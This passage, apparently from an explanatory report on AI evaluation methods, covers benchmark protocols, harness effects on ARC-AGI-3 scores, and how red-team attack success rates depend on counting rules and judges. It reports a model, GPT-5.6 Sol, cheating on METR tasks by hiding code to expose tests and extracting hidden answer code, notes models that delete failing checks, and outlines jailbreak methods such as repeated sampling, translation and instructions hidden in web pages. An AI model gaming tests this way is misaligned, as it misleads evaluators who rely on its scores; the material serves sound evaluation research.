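In practice, the prompts would tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which makes the inflation smaller. But the inflation grows with the number of prompts, so a developer that tried 500 would gain more from this mistake than an outside evaluator who could try only five.

Splitting the questions makes the final score less precise. If evaluators reserved a quarter of DualChem's 600 questions (150) for the evaluation set, a model with 67% accuracy would have a 95% margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, compared with 3.8 points if they used all 600. Many frontier models' scores could differ by less than that. The Network accepts that its percentages are rules of thumb, and that a very large benchmark doesn't need such a large share for tuning.

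When a benchmark has no split, the Network advises evaluators to make and document their own. This works for a single evaluator but not very well for a shared benchmark, since two laboratories could both follow the advice and still report scores on different questions. The publisher of a shared benchmark should therefore probably fix the split too.

### The settings to record

The same model can get very different scores on the same questions, depending on its settings. The Network asks evaluators to document these in particular:

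- Sampling parameters control how much chance there is in the model's choice of words. A higher "temperature" makes unlikely words more common, while "top_p" and "top_k" limit the pool of words it can choose from. Answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests together.
- Reasoning effort determines how much reasoning a model does before it answers. More effort generally improves the score and costs more, and the effect can be especially large in advanced mathematics.
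- The provider is the company that runs the model for the evaluator. Two providers can offer what is nominally the same model with different limits on the length of text, or with weights stored at lower numerical precision, which can make it perform worse.
- Safeguards may be on or off, and evaluators should justify their choice and describe any jailbreaks they tried. In a knowledge test with safeguards on, a refusal may count as a wrong answer, so a well-protected model can look ignorant.

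Evaluators also have to state how many times the model tried each question and how they combined the attempts. If a model has a 30% chance of getting a question right on each of five independent attempts, its average score is 30%. Pass@5 counts a question as solved if at least one of five attempts succeeds, which gives the model an 83% chance of getting credit. If the majority of the five answers has to be right, the chance falls to 16%. The average is a reasonable guide to everyday reliability. Pass@5 would suit a test of misuse in which an attacker can keep trying and recognise a success.

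### Running and debugging the test

The Network advises evaluators to begin with small runs, because finding a bug in the scoring code after ten questions wastes much less work than finding it after ten thousand. They should keep complete logs of the model's inputs and outputs and how the judge scored them, together with the exact versions of the model and the code. Nobody could tell from an average score alone why another laboratory got a different result.

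Evaluators then read transcripts, especially of failures and strange results. A model may have misunderstood the instructions or given the right answer in a format that the scoring software rejected. It may also have cheated by looking up the answers online, finding a solution file left in the test environment, or deleting a check that its code kept failing. Cutting off internet access prevents some of this cheating, and another language model can search large numbers of transcripts for the rest. Evaluators should also report any sign that the model recognised that it was being tested.

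The Network suggests catching faulty copies of a model by comparing early results with scores published by the developer or others, and investigating large discrepancies. This is sensible, but it could bias the results, because evaluators who look for mistakes only when their results differ from published scores will tend to miss mistakes that bring the two closer together. Checking a few results that agree would reduce this bias.

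### A one-page protocol

Here is a possible protocol for an imaginary benchmark, TimetableQA, which tests whether a model can read bus timetables. A charity that gives travel information wants to know whether it can rely on either of two models.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Objective | Decide whether the charity should use model A, model B or neither |
| Decision rule | Reject any model that scores below 90% |
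| Construct | Finding the right departure in a bus timetable, given a stop, a day and a time |
| Exclusions | Delays, fares, maps and languages other than English |
| Benchmark | TimetableQA version 1.0.0, with 800 questions, five on each of 160 timetables |
| Difficulty | Volunteers score 97%, and an older model scores 55% |
| Contamination | The timetables are fictional, and the answers are private |
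| Exploratory set | 1 timetable, 5 questions |
| Tuning set | 119 timetables, 595 questions |
| Evaluation set | 40 timetables, 200 questions |
| Elicitation | Try 20 prompts per model on the tuning set and keep the best one for each |
| Model settings | Default sampling values, written out in full; medium reasoning effort; the developer's own service; safeguards on; no internet access |
| Attempts | Five per question, averaged |
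| Scoring | Software compares the departure time with the correct one; refusals count as wrong and also get a separate total |
| Checks | Two people read 50 wrong answers and 50 right ones per model |
| Logs | All prompts, outputs and scores, with the date and the versions of the model and code |
| Result | Average accuracy with a 95% confidence interval that allows for related questions |

The charity's purpose explains most of these entries. Its callers will use the ordinary product, so the safeguards stay on and the reasoning effort is moderate. The two models can have different prompts because the charity would tailor its prompt to whichever model it chose. Each gets the same number of tries, so neither gains from extra tuning.

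All questions about one timetable go into the same set. If they were split between the tuning and evaluation sets, a prompt that happened to suit that timetable's odd layout would have an unfair advantage in the final test.

Grouping also affects the margin of error. Suppose model A gets 94% of its 1,000 answers right (200 questions with five attempts each). If all the answers were independent, the margin would be about 1.5 points, and the model would clearly be above 90%. But a model that misreads a timetable will probably get several questions about it wrong, and will often repeat the same mistake on each attempt. In the extreme case, all 25 answers about a timetable would be right or wrong together, and the evaluators would have only 40 independent results. The margin would then be about seven points, which is too wide to be sure that model A is above 90%.

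The charity could add more timetables, which would help much more than repeating the same questions. It should also write down the whole protocol before seeing any results, so that nobody can adjust the 90% threshold afterwards to favour a preferred model. Researchers call this preregistration. The Network describes it as best practice, but only in the guide's glossary, not as one of the steps.

### What the guide leaves out

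A protocol for frontier safety would be much harder to write, and the Network's guide covers only a small part of it. The guide deals mostly with capability tests in which a model answers questions. It leaves out red-teaming and other safeguard tests, propensity evaluations, and tests that need specialists to judge whether a model performs at a professional level. It also excludes uplift studies, which measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with an alternative such as an internet search. It does not explain how to build a benchmark or interpret the results.

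Of the four elements described earlier, the guide explicitly excludes red-teaming and has no method for scoring robustness or explainability. Its advice on logs and settings would help someone write a transparency report, but it contains no template for one.

Leaving out agents is a particularly large omission because the security incidents of 2026 involved models acting through tools. The Network says that much of its advice also applies to agents, but that testing them raises further questions about their reliability, the software around them and the closed environment they run in. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation to the result. She called the situation "a mess". The Network's members plan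 to pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

### How far the agreement goes

The guide grew out of the Network's San Diego meeting, which CAISI hosted. The Network published the conclusions in February 2026, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of agreement. Members agreed that evaluations need clear objectives and should in principle be repeatable by others. They also agreed that evaluators should include estimates of uncertainty, match the settings to the purpose of the test, and check quality even when resources are limited. The July guide turns these principles into specific instructions.

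The other areas of agreement had less effect on the guide. In San Diego, members wanted evaluators to describe each evaluation separately, make the main findings understandable to non-specialists and consider different languages and cultures, since safeguards may work differently across them. The July guide has no chapter on reporting and no instructions for testing in several languages. A laboratory could follow it, test only in English and fail to notice that a model's refusals are less reliable in Swahili.

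The members also left some questions open. They agreed that evaluators should test whole systems as well as models, but not on how to do so or on how flexible a report template should be. They were unsure whether every evaluation needs a risk model, which is a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The Singaporean, French and Canadian institutes have since each published their own views on an open question. Singapore's post covers testing systems, France's covers priorities when resources are limited, and Canada's, *What information should AI evaluators share?* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada), covers disclosure.

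The American account of the February statement is slightly more cautious than the British one. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes a "preliminary consensus", which its title limits to automated evaluations, whereas AISI's title refers to AI evaluations in general. NIST also notes that the consensus reflects much of CAISI's own work, including the draft that became NIST AI 800-2.

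That draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, was open for public comment in February, and the Network still cited it as an initial public draft in July. The Network intends its own guide to be used with the NIST draft, to which it refers evaluators for more detail on setting objectives, choosing benchmarks and writing code, and for some help with agents. The Network's guide gives more specific advice to third-party evaluators, especially on elicitation, which NIST calls performance optimisation. Both documents are guidance, whereas the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers' evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluator could use the Network's guide to help meet those requirements.

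Researchers outside government have also looked for common ground. By June 2026, a group called Evals-Consensus had published guidance based on a public consultation and a Delphi study, according to AI Evaluation Digest. In a Delphi study, experts rate a list of proposals separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings and rate the proposals again. The guidance covers how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, including how to build and maintain benchmarks, which the Network left out. Individuals and organisations around the world signed a statement supporting it.

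The outcome of a Delphi study depends heavily on the initial list and on who rates it. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) compiled recommendations on evaluation practice by searching two databases of papers and adding suggestions from people and organisations that had already published work on evaluation standards. This is a reasonable way to find established ideas, but it could easily miss practices that evaluators use every day and have never written up. Experts can also agree on a practice that makes little difference. To find out whether a procedure makes results more consistent, several laboratories would have to follow it independently on the same model and compare their scores.

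## Comparability: when two scores can be set side by side

Two scores are comparable if the difference between them reflects a difference between the models. If one model gets 70% on a hacking test and another gets 60%, the first may be better at hacking. But its testers may have given it better tools or marked its answers more generously, or the gap may be due to chance.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science separates how a model produces its outputs from how evaluators score them. Production covers the prompt, the model's settings and the harness, which is the software around the model during a test. Scoring covers the marking criteria and the person or program that applies them. In its guide, the Network asks for identical scoring but allows more variation in production.

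Few people would object to identical scoring, but it is hard to achieve. There is more disagreement about how models should produce the outputs being scored, because it isn't obvious which conditions are fair.

### The same conditions or each model's best

Identical test conditions can favour the model they happen to suit. Organisers could let each developer choose its own test setup, but the scores would then partly reflect the setups, and the richest developer might have the best one.

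The same model can get very different scores with different harnesses. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests of general intelligence, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). The benchmark consists of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people.

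The standard harness is the same for every developer's model. It gives the model all the information it needs to play, but the model has to choose what to record in its notes for later. The Provider Adapter harness uses memory features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations (OpenAI calls this condensing "compaction").

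| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The gap between the two headline scores is still 36 points when both harnesses use maximum reasoning effort, so it isn't explained by the different effort levels behind those scores. The harness also changes what a tester would conclude about reasoning. Extra effort makes almost no difference with the adapter but mostly helps a great deal with the standard harness, although there a little reasoning was oddly worse than none.

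OpenAI had already criticised the standard harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to how the harness handled the model's memory. The harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained Sol's reasoning and turned on compaction. OpenAI recommends these settings for comparing models because they match how people use its products.

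OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize's own runs support OpenAI's claim that the harness matters this much. The runs don't show that OpenAI's preferred settings make comparisons between developers fairer. OpenAI reported the gain for its own model, and a rival's model might gain just as much from features the rival designed. Until someone tests other models with their own developers' features, there is little to compare the 99.9% with.

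ARC Prize defends the standard harness partly because a shared interface allows like-for-like comparisons. It also believes that an AI able to learn any skill as efficiently as a person should be able to solve the games through that interface. Another practical reason to use the standard harness is that the adapter version of the test is nearly saturated, since Astra scored at least 96.7% on it at every level of effort. The standard harness understates what Astra can do, but it could still separate Astra from a stronger model.

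Many readers never learned that there were two harnesses. OpenAI gave Astra's 99.9% in its launch announcement, and news outlets widely compared it with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both models, the improvement is 55 points instead of 92, which is still very large, but about 40% of the apparent gain came from changing the harness. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 38.3% wouldn't be fair either, because Sol's score came from the public games and Astra's from a partly private set.

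Whether to test models under the same conditions or under each model's best conditions depends on the question. A government that wants to know how much damage a model could do needs to test it under its best conditions, since a determined attacker won't use a deliberately plain harness. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method improved a model should keep everything else the same.

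Best conditions are harder to define because they depend on how thoroughly the testers searched for them. Giving each model the same tuning budget would reduce this problem but would still favour a model the testers already knew well.

ARC Prize now plans to publish clearly labeled results from both a common harness and the developer's own, which seems like the best available compromise. Suppose model X scores 60% with the common harness and 75% with its developer's, while model Y scores 50% and 70%. X is ahead either way, so the choice of harness probably doesn't matter much to someone choosing between them. If Y instead scored 90% with its developer's harness, the ranking would depend on the harness, and any claim that one model is better would need to name the harness used.

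### One set of runs, three time horizons

Scoring can make just as much difference, even when outputs are produced the same way. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates frontier models, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

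METR (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and caught it cheating more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

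METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave Sol a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting these attempts as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

Suppose, for example, that a model attempts ten long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Only the first figure is below 50%, so the time horizon would be shorter than these tasks under the first rule and longer under the other two.

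Each of the three rules has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure could understate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for a different skill from the one METR set out to measure. If models cheat more on tasks they find difficult, discarding the cheating attempts leaves tasks that are unusually easy for them. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks.

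METR's usual rule is the most sensible for comparing models, mainly because METR has applied it to other models. But METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. The Decoder notes that only five of METR's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more, so a few results can change a long time horizon a lot. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview earlier scored at least 16 hours. Sol looks weaker than Mythos Preview under the usual rule and far stronger if cheating counts as success. Even under the usual rule, Sol's interval includes 16 hours, so the result doesn't establish which model is ahead.

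Applying the same rule also isn't enough if testers are better at catching cheating in some models than in others. OpenAI gave METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts, which presumably made cheating easier to detect. If another developer withheld this reasoning, METR might miss more of its model's cheating and count those attempts as successes, leaving the more open developer with the lower score.

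METR also believes that the wording of instructions can affect how often models cheat, so scores may depend on how the test is run as well as on how cheating is counted. A common protocol would therefore need to specify what testers tell the model about forbidden strategies and how they look for violations. It should also require testers to publish the score under each counting rule, as METR did, so that readers can see when the choice of rule changes the ranking.

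METR had no reliable time horizon for Sol, so it relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. It concluded that Sol was probably not much better than other leading models at software and research tasks.

### What happened when institutes tested together

The Network's members have run three joint testing exercises. The first two took place in San Francisco in November 2024 and Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). The Network published results from the third at its meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. There seems to have been no fourth, since the AI Security Institute's account of the Network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul mentions no new exercise.

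Members learned from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes" (UK AISI, *International joint testing exercise*). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards hold up in different languages. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third, which tested agents in two parts, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking.

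Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the UK took part in both the second and third exercises. The United States isn't among the listed participants, although the hacking tests used software from CAISI.

| | Second exercise: safeguards | Third exercise: leaks and fraud | Third exercise: hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | Models A and B, unnamed | Models E and F, unnamed |
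| Languages | Ten | Nine | Not a variable |
| Test items | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 tasks per language | 119 tasks from two benchmarks |
| Runs reported | One | One | Ten per task |
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with extra runs by Australia and Japan | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | The UK, the EU and Australia |
| Results | On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable | On average, A passed about 46% of tasks and B about 23% | E tended to do better than F, but their intervals overlapped slightly |
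| Disagreement between AI judges and people | Over 5% in six languages, up to 18.9% in Japanese | 15–36% for one judge and 23–41% for the other, depending on the language | Not measured |

Translation made it difficult to give models the same test. One English prompt in the second exercise treated T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a copyrighted work. The Canadian team assessed the Cantonese answers under Canadian law, and the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Helping to copy the poem was therefore legal there, so even an accurate translation of the prompt would not have tested what it was meant to test.

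Scoring caused bigger problems. In the second exercise, a language model judged the answers and people then checked them. The judge often approved an answer because it began with a warning, even if harmful advice followed. For example, someone asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model being tested explained how and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator rejected it because the tone and detail seemed to encourage the test.

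The two judges in the third exercise disagreed with people more often, on about 23% and 28% of tasks on average. The agents' tasks may have been harder to judge because each involved a series of actions. In one case, a judge identified that an agent had started a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal". After feedback from the second exercise, the organisers had also separated the judges' verdicts from the main annotation sheet so that the verdicts would not influence annotators. Some of the agreement in the second exercise may therefore have come from annotators following the judge.

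Using the same judge for all models would make the comparison less distorted. Suppose people would pass 46% of model A's runs and 23% of model B's, which were roughly the averages in the third exercise. A lenient judge that passes all of those runs, plus 30% of the runs people would fail, would give A 62% and B 46%. The gap would shrink, but A would still be ahead. If people scored A and the lenient judge scored B, both would get 46%, and the scores would no longer show any difference between the models.

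Real judges are harder to correct for than this one, because their mistakes vary. In the third exercise, both judges were stricter than people when grading in Mandarin Chinese but more lenient in most other languages. Using the same judge for every language could therefore still create a false difference between languages.

Human annotators weren't fully consistent either. They sometimes disagreed about whether the same run was harmful. Some gave a pass or fail wherever possible, while others chose "not applicable" more readily. This difference affected the score because the pass rate was the number of passes divided by all tasks, including those marked "not applicable". An annotator who changed eight doubtful passes to "not applicable" would lower a model's pass rate by about five percentage points without finding any more unsafe behaviour.

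The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent that failed a harmless task because it couldn't use a tool properly could be marked as failing even though it had done nothing dangerous. Seah and colleagues recommend looking at pass rates separately for harmful and harmless tasks, which would be especially important when comparing models that differ widely in competence.

The hacking tests gave both models the same starting conditions, and then varied them one at a time. Equal settings did not always have equal effects. Raising the temperature, or randomness, reduced model E's success but not model F's. The likely explanation is that F had other settings that excluded unlikely words, while E did not. Both models therefore had the same temperature without really having the same conditions. (The closing summary of the exercise names F as the affected model, and UK AISI repeats this,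 but the detailed results point to E.)

Other apparent problems turned out not to matter, such as the limit of 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt for each model. On the harder benchmark, E reached this limit in about 81% of its failures and F in 19%, which made the limit look unfair to E. Doubling it barely improved E's success rate, because E had mostly been repeating itself. Testers would not have known this without trying the higher limit.

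Faults in the test environment may have hurt F more than E. A keyword search found signs of them in 40% of F's failed attempts and 13% of E's. The instructions for one task called a file "encrypt.txt" when its real name was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model could probably have worked around many of these faults. But if F failed some attempts only because of them, part of E's small lead came from the environment.

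These exercises are better evidence of which details matter than of whether separate laboratories can reproduce each other's scores. Singapore ran most of the tests in two of the three parts in the table, and the institutes mainly varied different settings in the hacking part.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Two scores can differ by chance even when the tests were run and scored in the same way. Suppose testers ask two models to break into a simulated company network. Model A succeeds in 6 of 10 runs and model B in 3 of 10. Ten runs per model are too few to establish that A is better, even though it succeeded twice as often.

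One way to express this uncertainty is the Wilson interval, a range of success rates that fit the data reasonably well. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

The Wilson interval is about 31–83% for A and 11–60% for B. The simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable for small samples. If a model succeeded in all ten runs, the simpler formula would give a margin of error of zero, as though the model could never fail. The Wilson interval for the same result is about 72–100%.

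The intervals for A and B overlap a lot, but that doesn't rule out a real difference, so it's better to test the difference directly. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise about 37% of the time if both models were equally good and 9 of the 20 runs succeeded. A scored slightly higher, but this evidence is too weak to call it the more dangerous model.

If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need about 42 runs per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That could take a lot of computing time if each run lasts hours. A single run is quicker but can be very misleading. On one benchmark in the Network's hacking exercise, E succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 49% of tasks, and F did so on 57%.

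Repeating the same task isn't always the best use of money. Seah and colleagues found that uncertainty about the success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off. After that, testers who want to draw conclusions about hacking in general would learn more from testing on additional networks.

Shared benchmarks let testers compare models task by task, which can reduce the margin of error. Suppose models A and B attempt the same 100 tasks once each. Both solve 50, A alone solves 15, B alone solves 5, and neither solves the other 30. A therefore scores 65% and B scores 55%. If the models had attempted separate sets of tasks, the margin of error for this ten-point gap would be about 13.5 points, so the result would be inconclusive. Comparing the results on each shared task reduces the margin to about 8.5 points, which is just enough to conclude that A is better on tasks like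 these.

To do this calculation, a reader needs to know which tasks each model solved, not just the two overall percentages. Developers who publish only average scores therefore lose some of the benefit of using the same benchmark, although they could share task-level results without revealing the questions.

### Developers testing each other

Rival developers can also make results more comparable by testing each other's models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, which allowed each company to score its own models and its competitor's in the same way. But the two companies' tests differed, so a score from one still could not be compared directly with a score from the other.

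OpenAI and Anthropic may now make such testing more formal. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), citing The Information, reported in September that they were negotiating a legally binding agreement. Each company would access the other's commercial models through an API, an interface for sending requests from software, and look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. They had not concluded the agreement at the time, and its terms could still change.

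With API access, each company could use one harness for all the models, but it would face the problem that OpenAI raised about ARC-AGI-3. Anthropic's engineers know how to get the best out of Claude and might unintentionally choose settings that make an OpenAI model look less capable, and OpenAI's engineers could do the same to Claude. Each company could reduce this risk by telling the other which settings to use and checking a few transcripts before the full test. A model tested through a commercial product would also usually have its safeguards on, which can hide its full ability.

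Under the proposed terms, neither company would keep data from the other's models. This would protect trade secrets, but it could make mistakes hard to correct. METR could calculate Sol's time horizon in three ways because it still had records of the cheating attempts. If OpenAI and Anthropic had to delete their transcripts, they could not rescore old runs after finding a faulty judge or agreeing on a better rule. They would have to repeat the tests, possibly after the model had changed. An independent third party could keep the records under restricted access.

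## Red-teaming and the attack success rate

If OpenAI and Anthropic go ahead with testing each other's models, much of the work will probably be red-teaming. Red-teamers may use role-play, ask the same question repeatedly, translate a request, spread it over several messages, or use software to produce thousands of variants. When testing agents, they can also hide instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read.

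### Finding a weakness and measuring a rate

Some red teams aim only to find weaknesses. If testers get a model to build a phishing website, and can do it again, they have proved the weakness exists, however many earlier attempts failed. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" and don't object to it.

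The number of weaknesses a team finds is a poor basis for comparing models because it also depends on the testers' skill and time. A ranking based on these counts would penalise developers who test their models thoroughly.

Other red teams want a number they can compare, usually the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers use it to argue that one model is safer than another, that a new safeguard works, or that one attack method beats another. Chouldechova and her co-authors, all at Microsoft, argue that published rates often don't support these conclusions.

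### What an attack success rate estimates

The attack success rate (ASR) is usually the share of goals the red team achieves, not the share of attacks that succeed. A goal is something the team wants from the model, such as instructions for a phishing website, and the team may make many attempts at each one.

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, much as a poll estimates the views of a whole population. Three things define this probability: the criteria for success (s), the range of goals that matter (D), and the conditions of the attack (C), such as what the attacker knows and how many tries are allowed. If P is a goal drawn at random from D, and R is the response that the attacker gets under C, the probability is

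a = Pr(s(R, P) = 1),

where s equals 1 if the response really meets the criteria and 0 if it doesn't.

Two ASRs support a conclusion about which system is safer if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing, which the paper calls conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability. A medical trial that reported two-year survival for a new drug and three-year survival for the old one would fail the first condition, however many patients it enrolled.

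A poor choice of test requests can make an attack success rate misleading. Junjie Chu and colleagues wrote 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories in AI companies' usage policies. Even without a jailbreak, the models they tested complied with 31–52% of them. But one request in the adult category only asked for tips on using dating apps. In the political activities category, Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's ban. The Microsoft team checked the ten requests in this category against the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were clearly fine. Several asked whether the model could do something instead of asking it to do it.

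Comparing risk areas within one model is also difficult. If a model complies with 40% of requests about fraud and 10% of those about weapons, its protections against fraud may be worse, or the fraud requests may be milder. The comparison would make more sense if both sets were samples of real user requests, because the rates would then describe how often each kind of failure happens in use.

### How the counting rule changes the rate

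A red team that attacks each goal several times has to decide what counts as achieving it. Suppose the team tries three attack templates once each on ten requests. Template A works on requests 1 to 4, template B on requests 3 to 5, and template C on requests 6 and 7. The team could report any of these figures:

- 30%, because 9 of the 30 attempts succeeded.
- 40%, the rate of the best single template.
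- 70%, because at least one template worked on 7 of the 10 requests.

All three are accurate, and researchers have published versions of the last two under the same name, "Top-1". If the team used the same ten requests to choose the best template, the 40% figure is probably inflated too, just as a benchmark score is when the model was tuned on the test questions.

As with pass@5, repeating an attack raises the third kind of figure even if nothing about the attack improves. If each try succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − p)^K, so the probability of at least one success is

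1 − (1 − p)^K.

With p = 0.01, this is 1% for one try, about 10% for 10 tries, 39% for 50 and 98% for 392.

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared two attacks on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, had an ASR of 89%, while an established method, GCG, had 31%. GCG searches for text to add to a request. The researchers ran the search for 500 steps, then judged a single answer to the request with the final text added. Generation Exploitation varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. The researchers generated eight answers with each of 49 settings, or 392 answers per request. A scoring model picked the most promising answer, and the judge then decided whether it was harmful.

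Generation Exploitation therefore got 392 chances per request, while GCG got one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try would almost always count as a success for Generation Exploitation and almost never for GCG. It would have been fairer to score the answers to 392 of the versions that GCG produced during its search. GCG might still have had a lower success rate, but the published figures aren't enough to tell.

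Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the study to see how much the settings mattered. They generated 49 answers to each of the same 100 requests with each setting. The success rate for a single try stayed at around 20%, except at the highest temperatures. But the chance of at least one success in 49 tries rose considerably as the settings made the model's answers more random.

These results are compatible because the average doesn't show how success rates differ between requests. Suppose half of the requests succeed 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate for one try is 1%, and the ASR with 392 tries is about 50%. If every request succeeds 1% of the time, the average is the same, but the ASR with 392 tries is 98%. More random settings lowered the success rate of some easy requests but gave many previously impossible ones a small chance of succeeding.

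A red team can therefore get a high ASR with hardly any skill. The Microsoft researchers sent Llama 2 7B Chat each request 50 times, without a jailbreak and at a high temperature, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Of the 17 jailbreaks that Chu and colleagues had tested on this model, the best scored 88% (±4 points) with about 50 tries, and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But anyone who claims that a jailbreak works should at least show that it beats sending the plain request the same number of times.

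Llama 2 is long out of date, so these numbers can't be used to judge how well current models resist attack, but the same arithmetic still applies. If attacks succeed on 1% of tries against model X and 0.5% against model Y, Y is safer. However, if X's developer reports the success rate for one try and Y's developer reports the rate for at least one success in 50 tries, readers will see 1% for X and 22% for Y.

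No counting rule suits every purpose. To model a persistent attacker, testers could use the "at least one success" rule and set K to the number of tries the attacker could make before the developer closed the account. Publishing the rate at several values of K, including one, would let readers choose the one that fits their purpose. Some testers also measure the effort a successful attack takes, as one indicator of robustness.

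### When the judge makes mistakes

Even if two red teams use the same goals, attacks and counting rule, their judge may make more mistakes about one model than about the other. Two rates describe these mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes.

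Suppose testers make one try per goal and a is the true success rate. Real successes make up a share a of the answers, and the judge counts TPR of them. Real failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge counts FPR of those. The expected result is therefore

expected ASR = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable systems can get different scores from the same judge. The rates below reproduce their result.

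| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
| Share of verdicts that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Expected ASR | 46% | 60% |

System B looks much worse than System A, although attacks succeed equally often on both, because the judge misses more of A's harmful answers and wrongly flags more of B's harmless ones. The judge is right about 80% of answers from either system, so a developer that published only the judge's overall accuracy would not reveal the problem.

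Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that both of their judges often misclassified one kind of safe behavior by Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave their attack a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, so the choice of judge determined which model looked safer.

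Testers who know the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

This gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for system A.

To use this correction, testers need people to label a sample of answers from each system, and preferably from each attack method, because some attacks produce garbled answers that judges may misclassify. The sample must include enough real successes and failures to estimate both rates. The labelers also need a clear definition of success, which red-team studies rarely provide. The judge must be more likely to flag a harmful answer than a harmless one. If the two rates are equal, the judge's verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero.

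The correction also makes the result less precise. With 400 independent goals, system B's ASR of 60% has a margin of error of about five points. Dividing by 0.6 widens the margin to eight points, before allowing for any error in the judge's estimated rates.

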